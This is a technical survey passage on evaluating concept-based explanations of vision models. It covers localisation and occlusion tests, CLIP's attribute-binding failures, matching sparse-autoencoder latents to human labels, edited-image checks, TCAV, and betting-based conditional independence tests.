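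Better agreement with human labels doesn't mean better localisation either. On PACO-LVIS, the directions PCBM-CAV learned from human labels had a far higher ROC AUC than LF-CBM's caption-based scores, but their hit rate was slightly lower, at 51.7% against 55.5%. Some of the gap between EA-CBM and these older methods may come from how localisation was measured, since Grad-CAM is less reliable for a model that uses a single embedding than for one that averages a map. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because both versions have the same design.

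Even if the score peaks exactly on the right part, it may not depend on that part. Each patch in a transformer can carry information from elsewhere in the image, so the features on a wheel may encode "truck". Yan and colleagues therefore painted over the part with the average colour of the rest of the image, and compared the effect with painting over areas of similar size on the same object. When they trained EA-CBM on CUB without the blurring objective, its hit rate was 98.2%, but painting over the right part lowered the score more than painting over the other areas in only 66.6% of cases. With the objective, this share was 96.1%.

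The widely used concept embedding model (CEM) did far worse on PACO-LVIS. Its average precision was 86.8%, but removing the right part had a larger effect than removing a comparison area in only 51.3% of cases, which is about chance. The comparison areas matter because painted patches look unnatural and may themselves disturb a model. Pairs of images in which an object is edited out without leaving a patch provide a cleaner version of the same test.

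### Red cubes and blue spheres

Some concepts apply to only one object in a scene, and a score for the whole image may not show which one. In a photo of a white truck beside a red car, "red" and "truck" are both present, but the truck isn't red. Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is called attribute binding. The standard test is whether a model can distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere.

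CLIP is bad at this. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that two versions of CLIP scored 22.2% and 20.2% on CLEVR-bind, a benchmark of this kind where guessing gives 25%. The same models scored 71.3% and 63.1% on a benchmark built from naturally coloured objects, where guessing gives 50%.

Kang and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the geometry and that no amount of training can fix it. They require an image of two objects to be similar to the captions for both and dissimilar to all others. From this they derive that its embedding must point in the same direction as the sum of the embeddings for the separate objects. They also assume that giving an object an attribute adds roughly the same vector whatever the object is. Suppose "cube" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "sphere" is (0, 1, 0, 0), "red" is (0, 0, 1, 0) and "blue" is (0, 0, 0, 1). Then

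red cube + blue sphere = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

blue cube + red sphere = (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The two scenes have the same embedding, so no caption, probe or other function of that embedding can tell them apart. Kang and colleagues propose keeping CLIP's separate vectors for image patches and words, and training a small network on the table of similarities between them. This raised accuracy to as much as 39.9% on CLEVR-bind and 95.7% on the natural colours.

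Real CLIP embeddings don't behave this way, although the algebra is right. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear probes to read off the attributes of a particular object in CLEVR scenes, which show simple rendered shapes. The probes were right 96% of the time on CLIP's image embeddings and 66% of the time on those from a model trained to list attributes without linking them to objects. CLIP's image embeddings therefore contain information about which colour goes with which shape, and the failure occurs when they are compared with captions.

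Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer an explanation in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They found that a two-object scene's embedding is roughly the sum of two object vectors, as in Kang and colleagues' derivation, but that the vector for "red cube" contains more than the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube". On one set of rendered scenes, sums of object vectors accounted for 84% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings, compared with 71% for sums of separate concept vectors. When they subtracted the concept vectors, probe accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for single concepts, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects.

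The extra part seems to follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations they hadn't seen. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right concepts, but for image encoders they identified the right objects at most 20% of the time. If the image encoder has in effect memorised a separate vector for each combination, and the text encoder has memorised different ones, there is no reason to expect their vectors to match on a new combination. This is a plausible explanation of the failure, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

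Uselis and colleagues disagree with Kang and colleagues about whether the limit is inherent. They trained models with CLIP's two-encoder design from scratch on synthetic scenes of up to two objects, and scored them with the same cosine similarity. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them before they reliably recognised the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. The successful models combined concepts largely by multiplication. To see why this works, suppose red and cube are each +1, and blue and sphere are each −1. Multiplying colour by shape for each object and adding the results gives 1 + 1 = 2 for a red cube and a blue sphere, but −1 − 1 = −2 for a blue cube and a red sphere. Appending this sum to the four-number embeddings above would separate the two scenes.

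Uselis and colleagues have the better case. Kang and colleagues state their requirement as a set of inequalities, which many embeddings could satisfy, but their proof picks out the one embedding that maximises a particular sum. A small departure from that embedding can make binding possible. Their proof allows for random deviations in how an attribute shifts an object, but not for systematic ones like the product above. However, the successful models were given only artificial scenes, mostly as lists of symbols instead of pictures. Their success shows that a single vector can bind attributes to objects, but not that a model trained on web captions will learn to do it.

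A useful control for testing a caption such as "a red truck" on photos with several objects is a set of swapped scenes, where half the photos show a red truck and a white car and the other half show a white truck and a red car. Every photo contains a truck and something red, so a detector that only detects whether "red" and "truck" are present will have an AUC of about 0.5.

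## Matching discovered features to human labels and checking them with edited images

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are unlabeled, so researchers have to match them to concepts before testing them. In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues published a procedure that matches latents to existing human labels, then uses edited photos to check whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself. They applied it to CLIP and DINOv2.

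### Finding the latents that fit a label

A latent counts as "on" for a photo if its value is above zero. The simplest match for "striped belly" is the latent with the highest F1 against the human labels. F1 is a reasonable choice because *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compared 18 measures and recommends it as one of five for detecting labels that are too narrow or too broad.

However, autoencoders often split one concept over several latents. One latent might respond to striped bellies on sparrows and another to striped bellies on woodpeckers, so neither fits the label well alone. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a small set of latents step by step:

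1. Choose the latent that best fits the images labelled with the concept.
2. Remove the images it covers from the target.
3. Choose the latent that best fits the remaining target, and repeat until the set has three latents.
4. Stop early if a new latent doesn't raise the F1 of the whole set.

The set is on when any of its latents is on. To choose each latent, they recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

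F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

with β = 0.5. Precision matters more at this stage because a later latent can add missing images but can't undo a false positive. In this invented example, images 1 to 4 show a striped belly:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
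| Latent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Latent B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

One-to-one matching picks A, which has an F1 of 0.80. The greedy method starts with B, which has no false positives, and then adds the latent that best fits images 3 and 4, the ones B misses. This is C, which has an F0.5 of 0.71 on those two images, compared with 0.38 for A. Together, B and C are on for images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Taking the two latents with the best individual F0.5 would give B and A, which together cover the same images as A alone.

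The same thing happens with real latents. For one autoencoder with 256 latents, trained on the everyday scenes of the COCO dataset, ten latents chosen by individual F1 scored 0.08 after a correction for chance, while the greedy method scored 0.34. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per concept, half of CUB's 312 bird attributes needed five or fewer.

This method can't repair their own hypothetical example of a split concept, in which "striped belly" is divided into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. A set that is on whenever either latent is on would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies. Recovering the concept would require both latents to be on together, so the method helps when a concept splits into subtypes but not when it splits into components.

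### Why larger dictionaries match better by luck

Choosing the best of many latents inflates the score. If 10 of 100 photos show the concept and each latent is active on 10 photos chosen at random, a single latent has an average F1 of 0.10. The best of 128 averages about 0.37, and the best of 4,096 about 0.51.

Klotz and colleagues correct for this by running the same search on an autoencoder with random weights and subtracting its score:

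corrected matching score = score of the trained autoencoder − score of an untrained one

Only the autoencoder is untrained in this baseline. The embeddings still come from a fully trained CLIP or DINOv2, so the baseline resembles the random-direction test described earlier. In these tests, the untrained score rose steadily as the number of latents increased from 128 to 4,096, for both models and both datasets.

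Subtraction puts large dictionaries at a slight disadvantage, though. In the example above, a perfect dictionary of 128 latents could gain at most 0.63, and one of 4,096 only 0.49. Dividing by the maximum possible gain, as Cohen's kappa does, would remove this disadvantage.

Some baselines are also tougher than an untrained autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some parts of each autoencoder fixed at random values, or letting those parts change only slightly. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.69 on a test of how well individual latents capture labelled properties, compared with 0.72 for normal autoencoders. On a test that edits the model's activations, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Image autoencoders may behave differently, but one whose matching score beats that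 of an untrained autoencoder could still fail to beat a partly random one.

### Generated birds with one unusual attribute

A feature that closely matches the human label "striped belly" may still reflect the bird's species instead of its belly. Comparing photos within a species helps, but few species have both striped and plain bellies. Image generators can produce the missing combinations.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, generated 38,400 pictures of birds with one attribute their species lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An ordinary generator tends to draw a normal blue jay when given this request, so they generated two pictures in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that naturally has a yellow crown. The two pictures are tied together at first and then gradually diverge, so the crown carries over to the blue jay. For each combination, a vision-language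 model selected the best 50 of 500 pictures, and people then removed unreliable combinations, leaving 33 species and 32 attributes. In the human check, 98.9% of the labels were right for the 17 attributes that also appear in the 112-attribute version of CUB.

The table shows how often each detector reported the new attribute, which is visible, and the one it replaced, which isn't.

| Detector | Reports the new attribute | Reports the replaced attribute |
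|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model, species-level labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Concept bottleneck model, labels for each photo | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, attribute names as text | 45.5% | 26.8% |
| SigLIP 400M, attribute names as text | 45.7% | 18.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The first model's predictions matched 95.9% of CUB's labels for these attributes, but on the new pictures it predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one. It had mostly learned which attributes go with which species. Training on labels for each photo helped only a little.

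Bader and colleagues' conclusion that every bottleneck model does worse than chance, because none reaches 50% on the new attribute, seems too harsh. A coin flip would report both attributes equally often, whereas the concept embedding model reports the visible one more than three times as often as the missing one. CLIP and SigLIP instead had to pick one option from a group such as crown colours, or "none", and guessing would find the new attribute 9.3% of the time. Their text-derived scores therefore respond to what the picture shows, but the species still strongly influences them.

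A vision-language model chose the pictures in which it recognised the new attribute most confidently, which probably made the test easier for CLIP. But Bader and colleagues used only species that a bird classifier recognised in every trial picture. This made the misleading clue unusually strong and may have made the test harder.

### Before-and-after pairs

SUB has no picture of the same blue jay with its ordinary crown, so it can't show whether a latent changes when the crown does. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used Flux2, an image editor, to make two sets of image pairs. In synCUB, the editor changes one attribute of a bird in a real photo, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, guided by a second photo that shows the new attribute. In synCOCO, the editor removes every object of one kind from a scene, such as all the umbrellas. They didn't add objects because the results would often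 look unrealistic.

The researchers trained a classifier on the original photos and flagged any pair in which the classifier got the changed label wrong for either image. The classifier performed poorly, and its F1, averaged over attributes, fell from 0.42 on original bird photos to 0.28 on edited ones. Four of the researchers then reviewed pairs by eye.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
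| Flagged by the classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |
| Human review | flagged pairs only | every pair kept |

For the birds, the authors removed 130 flagged pairs and kept all the unflagged ones without looking at them. They later reviewed a mix of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs without knowing which was which, and rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. They estimated the remaining error rate at roughly 10%, based on the unflagged pairs. Including the flagged pairs suggests a rate of 12% to 16%, depending on whether they drew that sample before or after removing the 130 pairs.

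The flag was barely informative for synCOCO, so every pair needed review. Reviewers rejected 36.1% of the unflagged pairs and 37.3% of the flagged pairs they looked at, although they prioritised rare objects when choosing which flagged pairs to review. Most of the rejected unflagged pairs still showed part of the object.

The score for the edit test is simple. For each pair, the response of a matched set is +1 if the set switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. The researcher averages the responses for added attributes and for removed attributes, and calculates

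edit score = average response to additions − average response to removals

Suppose 100 edits turn a solid belly into a striped one. If the "striped" set switches on in 40 pairs and off in five, its average change is 0.35. If the "solid" set switches off in 30 and on in ten, its average change is −0.20. The edit score is the difference between the two, 0.55. A latent that detects the species would add nothing to the score, because the edits don't change the species. The maximum score is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, which has only removals, so scores on the two datasets aren't comparable.

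### Which measures notice an untrained autoencoder

Any useful measure should give a trained autoencoder a better score than an untrained one. Using CLIP embeddings, Klotz and colleagues applied five measures to trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations.

| Measure | What it measures | Separates trained from untrained? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Fit between latents and human labels | Yes |
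| Edit score | Response of matched latents to edits | Yes, with untrained scores near zero |
| Monosemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Hardly, on either dataset |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well a trained predictor can link latents to attributes | On COCO but not on CUB |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | No, the untrained one scored higher |

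The last result is less surprising given that random projections tend to preserve distances. An untrained autoencoder can therefore keep neighbouring images together without separating any concepts.

The monosemanticity score wasn't designed for averaging over whole dictionaries. Random directions in a trained embedding space also pick out fairly similar images, especially in a dataset where every photo shows a bird. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports the score of the best unit in each dictionary, which tends to rise with the number of units. For one type of autoencoder on CLIP's last layer, the best score rose from 0.57 to 1.00 as the dictionary grew 64-fold. Across all units, scores rose only until the dictionary was four times the size of the embedding, then declined.

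The formula itself may also have caused confusion. The 2025 preprint gives the score of a unit as

(1 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ, summed over all pairs of different images

Here N is the number of images, aₙ is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m. A unit that is fully active on ten identical images out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest would score about 0.0001, because the formula divides by the number of all pairs. The preprint reports scores of up to 1.00, so its calculations presumably divided by the total weight, Σ aₙ × aₘ, instead.

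This may explain a puzzling result in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026). The monosemanticity scores were tiny, from 0.0004 to 0.106, and the sparsest autoencoder scored lowest in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The earlier study found that greater sparsity raised the score. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that they trained on patches instead of whole images, but dividing by all pairs would produce the same pattern.

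They compared this monosemanticity score with an automated one, in which a language model describes a latent from captions of image patches and then predicts the latent's activations from that description. The two scores were largely unrelated. The autoencoder with the best automated score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001, while the one with the worst automated score (0.02) had a monosemanticity score of 0.058.

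The automated score needs more testing too. In a study with 16 people, two latents and 14 images, it correlated at 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87) with a score based on human predictions. Shuffling the captions brought the score down to about zero, but this rules out only the weakest null hypothesis. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can get automated scores close to those from trained models. Chiaburu and colleagues would need a similar control to show that their version does better.

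### Better matching can come with a weaker response to edits

Klotz and colleagues compared four types of autoencoder with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. TopK keeps the 32 largest activations for each image, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 32 per image across a batch. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first few latents have to reconstruct the input without the rest. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. The table shows the trends for CLIP embeddings as the dictionary grows.

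| Autoencoder | Corrected matching, birds | Edit score, birds | Edit score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | rises until 2,048, then drops | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls beyond about 1,000 |
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | follows matching | falls beyond about 1,000 |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | follows matching | rises until 2,048, then levels off |
| JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

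The TopK results on birds show most clearly the risk of choosing a dictionary size by label agreement alone. Agreement is highest with 2,048 latents, but the matched latents respond much better to edits in a smaller dictionary. A likely reason is that latents in larger dictionaries are more specialised. Each image activates 32 latents whatever the dictionary size, so the average latent is active for 25% of images in a dictionary of 128 but for less than 1% in a dictionary of 4,096. A specialised latent may fit the labelled photos of a few species very well and still miss the same pattern on another bird.

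On COCO, corrected matching increased with dictionary size for all four types and levelled off at roughly 500 to 2,000 latents. The edit score then fell for three of the four types.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is sensible for these datasets but may not apply elsewhere. They trained the bird autoencoders on only about 6,000 photos. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the error in reconstructing test embeddings rose as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. With DINOv2 embeddings, the edit score declined much less, and for Matryoshka on birds it was highest with the largest dictionaries.

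They also report a positive correlation between the matching and edit scores, but it holds only for birds. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for the greedy method and negative for one-to-one matching. Four types and six sizes give just 24 points, so a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.4. The COCO result therefore doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated, but it does mean that researchers can't substitute one for the other.

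All four types matched the labels much less well than linear probes trained on the same CLIP embeddings. Some of this gap is expected because a probe learns from the labels and can weigh every number in the embedding, while a matched set has at most three on-off latents. The gap also means that a failed match is poor evidence that CLIP lacks a concept, since the information may be in the embedding without having a latent of its own.

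### Side effects of editing

An edit tests an attribute fairly only if it leaves the others unchanged. Klotz and colleagues checked how often edits also switched the latents matched to other attributes on or off. On average, this happened in 21% of bird pairs and 12% of COCO pairs. They call these rates low, but if the bird figure covers all of the roughly 310 untouched attributes, a typical edit switches the latents for about 65 of them.

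Some of these changes are probably small fluctuations around zero, which cancel out in the edit score because they go in both directions. But if edited photos generally activate fewer latents than the originals, every removal in synCOCO will look a little more successful than it was. A useful control would be to have the editor reproduce a photo without removing anything, then subtract any change in the latents from the edit score.

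Researchers can also check which pixels an edit changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region that should change and accepts an edit only if that region changes enough and the rest of the image changes very little. This check would reject an edit that alters the background while repainting a bird's belly, but people still need to compare the original and edited images because it would miss a change in the belly's shape as well as its pattern.

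In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use the classifier they are explaining to check their edits. They remove a concept from photos of a class and treat the removal as successful if larger drops in the class's probability go with larger drops in the concept's estimated importance. This is a weaker check, because an edit that ruins the whole picture could lower both. One of their examples removes "sphericity" from a golf ball, which is hard to imagine doing without changing the ball in other ways.

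*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) used generated image pairs to help a language model name latents, then tested the names on separate real images. A name scored well if the model could use it to predict which images activated the latent. The table gives the average F1 in per cent, where 50 is guessing. "Random images" means that the model saw ordinary low-activation images for contrast instead of generated ones.

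| Images and model | Random images | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces, GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic faces, Qwen3-VL | 66.9 | 64.7 |
| Tissue samples, GPT-4.1 | 68.4 | 60.5 |
| Satellite images, GPT-4.1 | 69.6 | 65.2 |

Meissen and colleagues argue that generated pairs suit local features that an editor can add or remove, such as glasses, but not a concept like "open water", which may fill the whole picture. The results for tissue and satellite images support their claim about concepts that may fill the picture. The benefit for faces is doubtful, since it was only 1.3 points with one model and reversed with the other.

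### Errors in the labels

Both scores in Klotz et al. depend on the original annotations, because the edit test covers only the latents that the matching step selected. If wrong labels cause that step to select the wrong latents, the edit score will be low even if the dictionary contains a suitable one.

Klotz and colleagues give several examples from the photos that most strongly activated a matched set of latents. For "orange upperparts", three of the top four birds were orange but had negative labels, because the orange was on their underparts. The latents apparently encoded the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", one of the top birds was striped but mislabelled, so a correct match counted as an error. For "purple underparts", which very few CUB birds have, none of the top four photos showed the attribute.

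The COCO label "sports ball" shows why the edit test is still worth running. All four top photos were tennis scenes, but only two clearly contained a ball and only one had the label. A latent for tennis would match "sports ball" fairly well in a dataset with many tennis photos. Removing the ball while leaving the player, racket and court would show whether the latent responds to the ball.

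## From detecting a concept to explaining a model

A concept score can agree perfectly with people and still have no effect on a classifier's decisions. Take the truck and boat photos from the within-class example, and suppose that each embedding has two coordinates, (t, w). The first is 1 for a truck and 0 for a boat. The second is 1 if wheels are visible and 0 if they aren't. A classifier computes its truck score as

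y = 1 × t + 0 × w

The direction (0, 1) detects wheels with a ROC AUC of 1. But hiding a truck's wheels changes only w, so y stays the same. The decision therefore doesn't depend on wheels, even though the embedding contains information about them.

The two are easy to confuse because wheels are visible in 90 of the 100 truck photos and 10 of the 100 boat photos, which gives y and w a correlation of 0.8. Anyone who compares the classifier's outputs with the "wheels" scores will find a strong association.

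*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, includes an example from a trained network. In one task, which involves robots, the list of concepts omits an important one, foot shape. A probe trained on a concept embedding model's embeddings of robots with new types of feet recovered the foot shape with 99% accuracy, yet the model made little use of it. A probe trained only on the familiar types was between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones, so the embeddings contained the foot shape in a form that a classifier trained on familiar feet couldn't reliably detect.

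The most direct way to test whether a model uses a concept is to change the concept and see whether the output changes, as Canizales and colleagues did by erasing concepts from embeddings. Ozdemir and colleagues tried something similar with EZPC, which rewrites CLIP's score for a class as a sum of one term per concept. They removed the largest terms and measured how far the class score fell. But the fall always equals the sum of the removed terms, so the score would fall even if the concept directions were meaningless. A more convincing test would be to edit the embedding itself, rerun CLIP's original classifier, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

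### TCAV and its significance test

The best-known test of use is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced for ordinary image classifiers. It starts with a linear probe that separates images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. The probe's weight vector, rescaled to length one, is the direction v. For each image x of a class, such as zebras, TCAV then computes a directional derivative:

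S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the output of one layer of the network, h is the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from it, and ∇h is the gradient of h. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the layer's output moves in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive.

A direction learned from random images will also have some TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each probe, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that instead compares the concept's scores with those from probes trained to separate one set of random images from another. The average of these random scores is often very close to 0.5.

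Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in an experiment where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed on it. The word always matched the photo in one training set and was less reliable in the others. They then tested the networks on photos without words to find out whether each relied on the picture or the word. TCAV scores closely matched the results. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the words became less reliable. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, correctly identified whether the picture or the word mattered more only 52% of the time.

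The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can detect whether a model uses a concept when the concepts are as distinct as a picture and a printed word. TCAV can fail when concepts occur together. In the truck example, the average embedding is (0.9, 1) for photos with wheels and (0.1, 0) for photos without. Their difference gives a "wheels" direction of (0.8, 1), or (0.62, 0.78) after rescaling. This direction still ranks every photo with wheels above every photo without, because a boat with wheels scores 0.78 and a truck without them scores 0.62. The gradient of y is (1, 0), so the directional derivative is 0.62 for every photo and the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, even though the classifier ignores wheels.

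The t-test can't detect this error, since retraining with other random images would give much the same direction. A negligible effect can also pass the test easily. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 is 4.5 standard errors above 0.5. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100% for the t-test on the concepts it considered, and 0% for a permutation test that shuffles the labels of the concept images. It explains that the directions from shuffled labels aren't normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary.

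Another weakness is that TCAV counts only the sign of each derivative. *α-TCAV* (2026) reports that this can make the score's variance large and may keep it from vanishing. The extreme case is the last layer of a linear classifier, where the gradient is the same for every photo, so the TCAV score must be 0 or 1. If the derivative is near zero, a tiny change in the direction can flip the score.

CLIP's own classification rule is linear in this sense, because the class score is the inner product of the image embedding, already rescaled to length one, and the caption embedding for the class. The directional derivative is therefore the inner product of the caption embedding and the concept direction, which is the same for every image. Uncentred caption embeddings nearly all have positive cosines with one another, so almost any text-derived direction would get a TCAV score of 1 for almost any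 class. TCAV is more informative for earlier layers and for networks with a nonlinear classifier.

### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, replaced the derivative with tests of statistical independence. They proposed three null hypotheses for a concept such as "wheels" and a classifier's score for a class such as "truck":

1. Across all images, the class score is independent of the "wheels" score.
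2. The class score is independent of the "wheels" score once the scores for all the other listed concepts are known.
3. For one particular image, fixing the "wheels" score as well as some other concept scores makes no difference to the distribution of the class score.

The second is a hypothesis of conditional independence. To test it, a program starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis, one photo at a time:

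1. Choose what fraction v of the current wealth to bet, before looking at the photo.
2. Compute the photo's class score and concept scores.
3. Make a fake record by replacing the "wheels" score with a random draw from the values that are plausible given the other concept scores.
4. Rate the real and the fake record with a function learned from earlier photos, which gives higher ratings to records that look real.
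5. Convert the difference between the two ratings into a payoff κ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the real record has the higher rating.
6. Multiply the wealth by 1 + v × κ.
7. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth has reached 1/α, and otherwise continue with the next photo.

For a 5% significance level, α is 0.05 and the target is 20. If the program bets half its wealth each time and always gets a payoff of 0.3, its wealth grows by 15% per photo and passes 20 after 22 photos. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 photos. Real payoffs vary, and a win of 0.3 followed by an equal loss leaves 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98 of the original wealth.

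If the null hypothesis is true, real and fake records have the same distribution, so the average payoff is zero for any rating function. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the program can therefore check the wealth after every photo and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Checking an ordinary p-value after every photo and stopping as soon as it fell below 0.05 would produce far more than 5% false positives.

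Testing several concepts raises the wealth required for a rejection. With 20 concepts, the first rejection requires 20/0.05 = 400, the second 200 and the third 133. This controls the false discovery rate regardless of how the concepts depend on one another. Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly the program rejects them, but note that they have no statistical guarantee for these rejection times.

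The researchers applied the tests to the zero-shot classifications of eight vision-language models. For comparison, they ranked concepts by their weights in post-hoc concept bottleneck models. The F1 column shows how well the concepts identified as important matched the human labels for the class or image. In the Animals with Attributes 2 dataset, the labels apply to whole animal classes.

| Test | Dataset | Agreement between models' rankings | F1 |
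|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Animals with Attributes 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Conditional independence | Animals with Attributes 2 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Bottleneck weights | Animals with Attributes 2 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Single image | CUB | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The F1 scores are weak evidence of which concepts a classifier relies on, because the human labels record what an animal looks like. If a model recognised polar bears by the snow around them, a correct test would rank "snow" highly and get a lower F1 score as a result. The 0.93 on CUB also doesn't validate the concept directions, because Teneggi and Sulam gave the test human labels in place of the models' concept scores.

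A class score can depend statistically on a concept that the classifier doesn't use, which is a deeper problem with treating dependence as importance. Teneggi and Sulam prove that independence isn't equivalent to the classifier's weights being perpendicular to the concept direction, and they conclude that a concept can be important even when the two are perpendicular. In the truck example, the classifier's weights (1, 0) are perpendicular to the wheels direction (0, 1), so changing w can't alter the output. The first test would still reject independence because of the correlation of 0.8. Rejecting the first hypothesis shows that the concept and the score are associated, which is a much weaker finding than that the classifier uses the concept. On the animal dataset, the tests rejected the null hypothesis for most concepts more often than the 5% expected by chance, so Teneggi and Sulam had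 to count only the ten highest-ranked concepts as important.

The conditional test works better if the list of concepts includes whatever the classifier uses. If "truck" is on the list, "wheels" adds nothing once t is known, but if the only other concept is "wet", the test will probably still reject. If the list has both "wheels" and "tyres", each may look unimportant given the other, even if the classifier relies on wheels. The result therefore always depends on the list, and a report should print the whole list next to it.

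### What has followed

The guarantee for the conditional test requires fake records drawn from the true conditional distribution, which nobody knows for real embeddings. Teneggi and Sulam estimated it from data. If the estimate leaves out a relationship, such as wheels usually appearing with metal, the fake records will differ from real ones and the wealth may grow even when the null hypothesis is true.

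*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) presents a betting test that is meant to keep working when the program has to estimate the conditional distribution as the data arrive. According to the paper, false rejections cannot be controlled exactly in general without further assumptions, but it gives theoretical and experimental evidence that the error rate can stay close to its target.

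*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies bets based on prediction error. A model predicts an outcome from the real record and again from the fake one, and the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × (error with the fake − error with the real)

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5 and errors of 0.4 and 0.2, the wealth grows by 10%. Applied to concepts, the outcome would be the classifier's output, and the bet would pay off when the real "wheels" score helps to predict it.

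Other work has moved towards larger sets of features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that keep the correlations in the data but have no association with the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it stands out from its copy, which controls the false discovery rate across hundreds of latents. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies hierarchical testing to a similar question. These are better statistical tools, but they still test only for association, so showing that a model uses a concept still requires an experiment that changes the concept.

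### Leakage, disentanglement and impurity

The scores in a concept bottleneck model can contain more information than their names suggest. The model therefore may not avoid the problem, even though its final classifier receives only concept scores and has to use them. Debole and colleagues measured this extra information in three ways in their 2025 study.

Their leakage measure starts by sorting the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the class. Two linear classifiers then predict the class from the first concept, the first two, and so on. One uses the model's concept scores and the other uses the human labels. The gap is the first classifier's F1 minus the second's, and

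leakage = sum of the positive gaps / sum of (1 − F1 from human labels)

Suppose the human labels give three concepts F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's scores give them 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3, 0.25 and 0, so leakage is 0.55/1.0 = 0.55.

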